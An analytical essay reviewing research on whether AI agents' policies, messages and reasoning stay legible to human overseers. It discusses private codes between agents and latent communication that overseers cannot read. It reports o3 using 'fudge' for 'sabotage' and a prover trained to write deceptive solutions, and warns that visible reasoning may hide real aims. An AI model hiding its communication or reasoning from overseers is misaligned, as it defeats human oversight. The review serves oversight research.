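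Reasoning can become hard to read even when a model trains alone. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers sets no limit on how far the written reasoning may drift from human language, whereas training on fixed examples does. In their experiments, drift appeared when models had to learn new kinds of reasoning, and separate runs drifted in different ways. One model might therefore be unable to follow the reasoning of another trained on the same tasks.

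They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift covers final answers as well as reasoning, so drift can rise even when the reasoning stays the same. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time. If a model goes from 99% to 99.99% accuracy without changing its reasoning, its measured drift on the answer alone rises from about 1.2 to 3.0. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model reaches right answers from reasoning that leads people to wrong ones, its words have changed their meaning. That may be true of some hard problems, but the proof doesn't show that useful reasoning has to be unreadable.

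Other models can also struggle to use strong models' reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models incomplete reasoning from 12 models and tested whether the weaker models could finish the task. The reasoning of the best-performing and most efficient models helped least. Since reasoning can become less usable without any co-players, a loss of readability during joint training doesn't by itself show that the other agents caused it.

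There is little evidence on whether learning among other agents makes language models' policies simpler and more legible. None of these experiments trains the same model both alone and among other agents, on comparable tasks and for the same amount of training, and then scores both versions for simplicity and predictability. He and colleagues came closest by comparing training for one player, a whole team and both teams, but they had no version trained alone, and they tracked changes in speech mainly for the one-player version. Without that comparison, researchers can't separate the effect of co-players from the effects of reinforcement learning in general.

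## What simple or complex policies would mean for human oversight

People who oversee AI agents need to predict what an agent will do and notice when something has gone wrong. But an agent's reward is directly affected by how well its co-players understand it, not by how well its overseers do. Training among other agents can therefore produce a policy that co-players understand but people don't, or the reverse.

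### Clear to agents, clear to people

| | Legible to people | Not legible to people |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible to other agents** | Agents that tell teammates what they see in human words. Overseers can follow the messages and compare them with events. | Hanabi partners with a private code. They coordinate well, but overseers can judge them only by results. |
| **Not legible to other agents** | A program whose developers can read the code but whose rivals can't. Overseers can check it, and rivals find it harder to exploit. | One of those Hanabi agents with a stranger. Neither the stranger nor the overseer understands its hints. |

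Overseers can easily miss a private code that works, because the agents using it score very well. If an agent confuses its partner, developers can at least tell from the low score that something is wrong. In competitive games, confusing a rival raises an agent's score, so developers don't get that warning.

Training with co-players rewards an agent only for being legible to those co-players. Two Hanabi agents with a private code earn the same points whether or not a spectator knows the code, so training doesn't make it any clearer to the spectator. The spectator can affect training only by acting on what they see, for example by discarding agents they can't follow. But developers also care about speed and accuracy, which can favour agents that people can't read.

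Language-model agents usually write text for one another. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which only the last agent writes anything. Each agent feeds its own internal activity back in as its next input, without choosing any words, and then passes its stored activity to the next agent. The system was up to 14.6% more accurate than agents that exchanged text, produced 71% to 84% less output, and ran about four times as fast. In a chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver, an overseer could read only the solver's answer.

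The method needed no training, so the pressure came from developers looking for efficiency, not from co-players. It didn't help everywhere, and a mid-sized model did slightly better with text on one set of easy science questions. But the advantage seems fairly general. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that a similar exchange of internal states beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of models and tasks in one of its test settings. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, acknowledge that human language supports oversight but argue that it limits how well agents can coordinate.

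### When people can follow too

AI policies are more likely to be legible to people when they are trained alongside people, or when training includes a substitute such as human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play. The cars earned a point for reaching their destination and lost one for crashing or leaving the road. They learned to drive competently but rather aggressively, threading through narrow gaps. The researchers then trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, and penalised the self-play cars for departing from its behaviour. In tests among recorded human drivers, the share of runs in which the car caused a collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%.

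This is good evidence that a little human data can move self-play towards human conventions, but weaker evidence about legibility, because the recorded drivers couldn't react to the cars and nobody asked people to predict what the cars would do. The cars also left the road slightly more often (1.4% of runs, up from 0.6%).

*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) paired language models with real people. Players named pictures that differed in shape, colour and number, starting from made-up words with no structure. The study compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of a person and a Llama 3 model, and pairs of models. All three kinds of pair developed words they could communicate with. Pairs of models developed less varied vocabularies and more often used the same word for several pictures, while the mixed pairs' vocabularies were closer to those of people. The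 model's weights never changed, so it adapted only through the growing list of words in its prompt. Even so, the result suggests that a human partner can make a shared code more natural to people.

Shared records can also help. The human Hanabi players who publish their conventions also teach them, and the site where they play keeps public logs. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses 9,017 plays by 155 people from these logs. An outsider can therefore learn the rules and check whether players follow them. These players have to explain their conventions because newcomers are human, but a code can pass to new language models without becoming any clearer to us, as happened with the treatment codes in *GlossoGen*.

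Agents that communicate in human words can still be hard to oversee, because they can change what the words mean. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning. The paper proposes testing agents on shared events and letting them rely only on terms they apply in nearly the same way. This reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% in language models. The test certifies only that the agents agree with each other, so they could all share a meaning that people don't expect. An overseer who can see the test events could check for this by labeling the events and comparing those labels with the agents' labels.

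### What simple behaviour gives an overseer

Simple policies take fewer tests to characterise. Suppose an engineer expects an agent to follow a particular finite automaton and can test it only by playing against it and restarting it. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives a limit on how many tests a standard method needs to guarantee that any difference will show up. Apart from a constant factor, the limit is

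n² × i^(e + 1),

where n is the number of states in the expected policy, i is the number of different inputs it can receive, and e is the number of extra states the real agent might have. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only inputs are the opponent's two moves, so i is 2:

| States in the expected policy | No extra states | Up to 5 extra | Up to 10 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 8 | 256 | 8,192 |
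| 20 | 800 | 25,600 | 819,200 |

The number of tests needed depends on the number of possible inputs and the size of the expected policy, but the number of extra states the actual policy might have matters more because it appears in the exponent. With 1,000 possible inputs, even a one-state policy with up to two extra states could take a billion tests, and a language model can receive far more inputs than that.

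Overseers therefore benefit most when they have reason to believe that an agent has no extra states. Rubinstein's penalty on states would give them such a reason, but ordinary neural network training doesn't include that penalty.

Simple rules also make violations easier to spot. Two Tit for Tat players who make errors in 1% of moves eventually defect about half the time. If one of them starts breaking its rule in 10% of rounds, it still defects about half the time, because the violations turn cooperation into defection as often as the reverse. An overseer who tracks only the defection rate would miss the change, but one who knows the rule would see violations become ten times as common. After about 48 rounds on average, the record would be a thousand times more likely under the new behaviour than under the old.

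Changes in an agent's policy are easier to notice when the policy is predictable as well as simple. An agent that chooses between two moves by tossing a fair coin follows a simple rule, but either move is consistent with that rule, so an overseer would need a long record of moves to notice a change.

### What a simple rule can leave out

Tests can miss a response that rarely occurs. For example, an agent might cooperate until its opponent has defected ten times in a row, and then defect forever. Only one of the opponent's 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves triggers the change. This rule fits in one sentence but needs 11 states, so a short description doesn't guarantee that a few tests will be enough.

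*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager, 2024) partly eases this problem by showing that two standard kinds of test suite catch faults even in machines with many extra states, as long as every state lies within a few moves of those the expected policy would visit. That doesn't help here, because the harmful state is ten moves from the start, and a suite that tested only three moves ahead would pass the agent.

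A simple policy can also be bad for everyone. When agents are penalised for complexity, the simplest stable policy is to always defect. Piche and colleagues' language models learned from ordinary training to always ask for everything. Overseers could at least recognise such a policy quickly and replace the agent, but they shouldn't assume that a policy is safe because it is easy to read.

People who understand each agent may still not understand the group. Crespi, Custode and Iacca point out in *Towards interpretable policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning tasks* that inspecting a trained agent may be enough when it acts alone, but that a team's collective behaviour needs separate analysis. If 12 agents each have four states, the group can be in almost 17 million combinations of states. Simulating such a group takes little compute if the agents follow simple rules, but the simulation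 may still be a poor forecast, since the mix of even four simple strategies can change chaotically. Language-model agents add another difficulty. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) notes that an agent's willingness to cooperate depends on its initial prompt, so someone who tested an agent under one prompt would have to test it again under another.

### Policies that people can read

Developers don't have to wait for co-players to reward legibility to people. They can restrict training to policies in a readable form. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, did this at Google DeepMind by having a language model write each policy as a commented program. Their method repeats four steps:

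1. Play all the existing programs against one another.
2. Calculate an equilibrium, meaning a mixture of these programs that none of them can beat.
3. Show the language model the opponents' code, or a description of it, and ask for a program that beats the mixture.
4. Add the new program to the collection and start again.

An established method called Policy-Space Response Oracles uses the same loop but trains a neural network in step 3. Hennes and colleagues ran 20 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the simplest version, the model wrote each program once. In another, it could revise a losing program up to ten times. A third used AlphaEvolve, a system that makes many variants of a program and keeps working on those that score well.

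They tested the final mixtures in two games. The first was rock-paper-scissors, played over 1,000 throws against 43 programs from past competitions. The second was Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, played over 100 hands against a near-equilibrium strategy and two crude ones, one that always called and one that always folded. "Worst loss" is the average loss to the opponent that won by the most.

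| Player | Rock-paper-scissors: average score | Rock-paper-scissors: worst loss | Poker: average score | Poker: worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Programs, with up to ten revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Neural networks, same loop | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Language model choosing every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | – | – |
| Contextual regret minimisation (a self-play method) | 164.8 | 16.3 | – | – |
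| Near-equilibrium poker strategy | – | – | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The programs easily beat the neural networks trained in the same loop, but in rock-paper-scissors this shows little, because those networks did much worse than a player who throws at random and averages about zero. Contextual regret minimisation beat the programs on both measures. The poker result is more impressive, because the AlphaEvolve programs lost little to the near-equilibrium strategy and earned far more than that strategy did against the opponent that always called. Readable policies can therefore be competitive in small games. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in games as large as StarCraft.

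The programs were readable but not simple. The best one in rock-paper-scissors runs 32 predictors at once and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its score, so a predictor with twice the score gets 32 times the weight. It also estimates how the opponent is predicting its throws, and plays to beat the opponent's likely response. A good poker program is easier to follow. It estimates how often the opponent folds and calculates what a raise is worth. It raises with any cards against a player who always folds, and stops bluffing against one who always calls.

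This supports the view that competition rewards sophistication, and shows that a sophisticated policy can still be legible. But nothing in the setup encouraged legibility except that the policies were written as code. The researchers scored programs on their results, without penalizing tangled code, and showed that the programs were interpretable by reading some of them. They didn't test whether other people could use the code to predict a program's moves.

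In *A Population-Based Approach for Multi-Agent Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Crespi, Ferigo and colleagues (2023) trained teams of 12 agents to fight on a grid. Each agent used a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. An evolutionary algorithm chose the questions, and each agent learned by trial and error which action to take at the end of each branch. Teams eliminated the enemy in 81% of test games on average when each agent's tree evolved in its own population, and in 51% when all 12 agents shared one tree structure. Results for the separately evolved teams ranged from 1% to 98% between runs.

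One of these trees had 13 questions and 14 possible endings. The researchers could see from it that the agent circled to the top left and attacked from behind. They could also see that the agent had reached one ending too rarely to learn a sensible action there. A tester who only watched the battles would probably have missed that ending. However, the enemy moved at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether such small trees could compete with capable rivals.

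### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

For agents that give answers in text, developers can put a checker into the training game. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed why this might be necessary. When they trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded only correct answers, it got better at maths, but its written solutions became harder to follow. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

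The researchers then trained two models in alternation. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger prover earned reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and in its deceptive role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated as correct. Each new verifier trained on the deceptive solutions from earlier rounds, which made it less likely to accept incorrect solutions. Over the rounds, people also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the prover had received no reward for being clear to people.

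This is encouraging because making solutions legible to one agent also made them legible to people. But the result seems to depend on the verifier's size. The method worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but less legible solutions. The incentive to deceive may also matter. Rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, with no assigned roles, did not significantly improve people's judgments, although that pilot study had design flaws. The training also produced a model that was good at writing subtly wrong solutions, which is useful for testing checkers but unsuitable for release.

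The clearer solutions were less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy in the 2024 work at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They avoided nearly all of this loss by training a solver to get the right answer, then a separate translator to turn its solution into one that a verifier could check. On school maths problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the solver with the translator 56.9%, while their version of the original method scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee add that this version had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They didn't test the translations on people.

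*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* also suggests that accuracy and legibility can go together. Of the 12 models tested, Kimi K2 Thinking was among the three or four most accurate, and its reasoning was the most useful to weaker models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced the second least useful reasoning, but the overall correlation between accuracy and usefulness was only −0.39. Common reward models didn't favour the more useful reasoning, so developers who want it probably have to reward it deliberately.

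### Whether the readable part drives the behaviour

A readable explanation may not describe the real cause of what an agent does. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) calls a model's visible reasoning "suggestive evidence, not proof of mechanism", since models can leave out what influenced them or justify a choice they made for other reasons. Kim and Lee's translator, for example, is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier, not for describing how the solver reached that answer.

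Kirchner and colleagues reply that people often need to know only whether an answer is right. If every step of a proof is valid, it doesn't matter how the author found it. They also warn that rewarding a model's private reasoning for looking clear could teach it to hide its aims, which is another argument for a separate translator. Their first point is convincing for maths, but it helps much less with an agent's future conduct. An overseer can't tell from a sound justification for cooperating today what the agent will do after a defection it has never encountered.

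Developers can also try to make a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that the reasoning is verifiable, meaning someone can check it step by step, or causally important, meaning the answer depends on it. The paper proposes rewards that improve both properties.

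The objection is weaker against programs and decision trees, because the code an engineer reads is the same code that determines the moves. Comments can be wrong, and readers can overlook some effects of a long program, but they can run any part of it on situations that have never come up. That advantage would shrink if the program used a neural network to make the important decisions, because the code would then show when it calls the network and how it uses the output, but not how the network produces that output.
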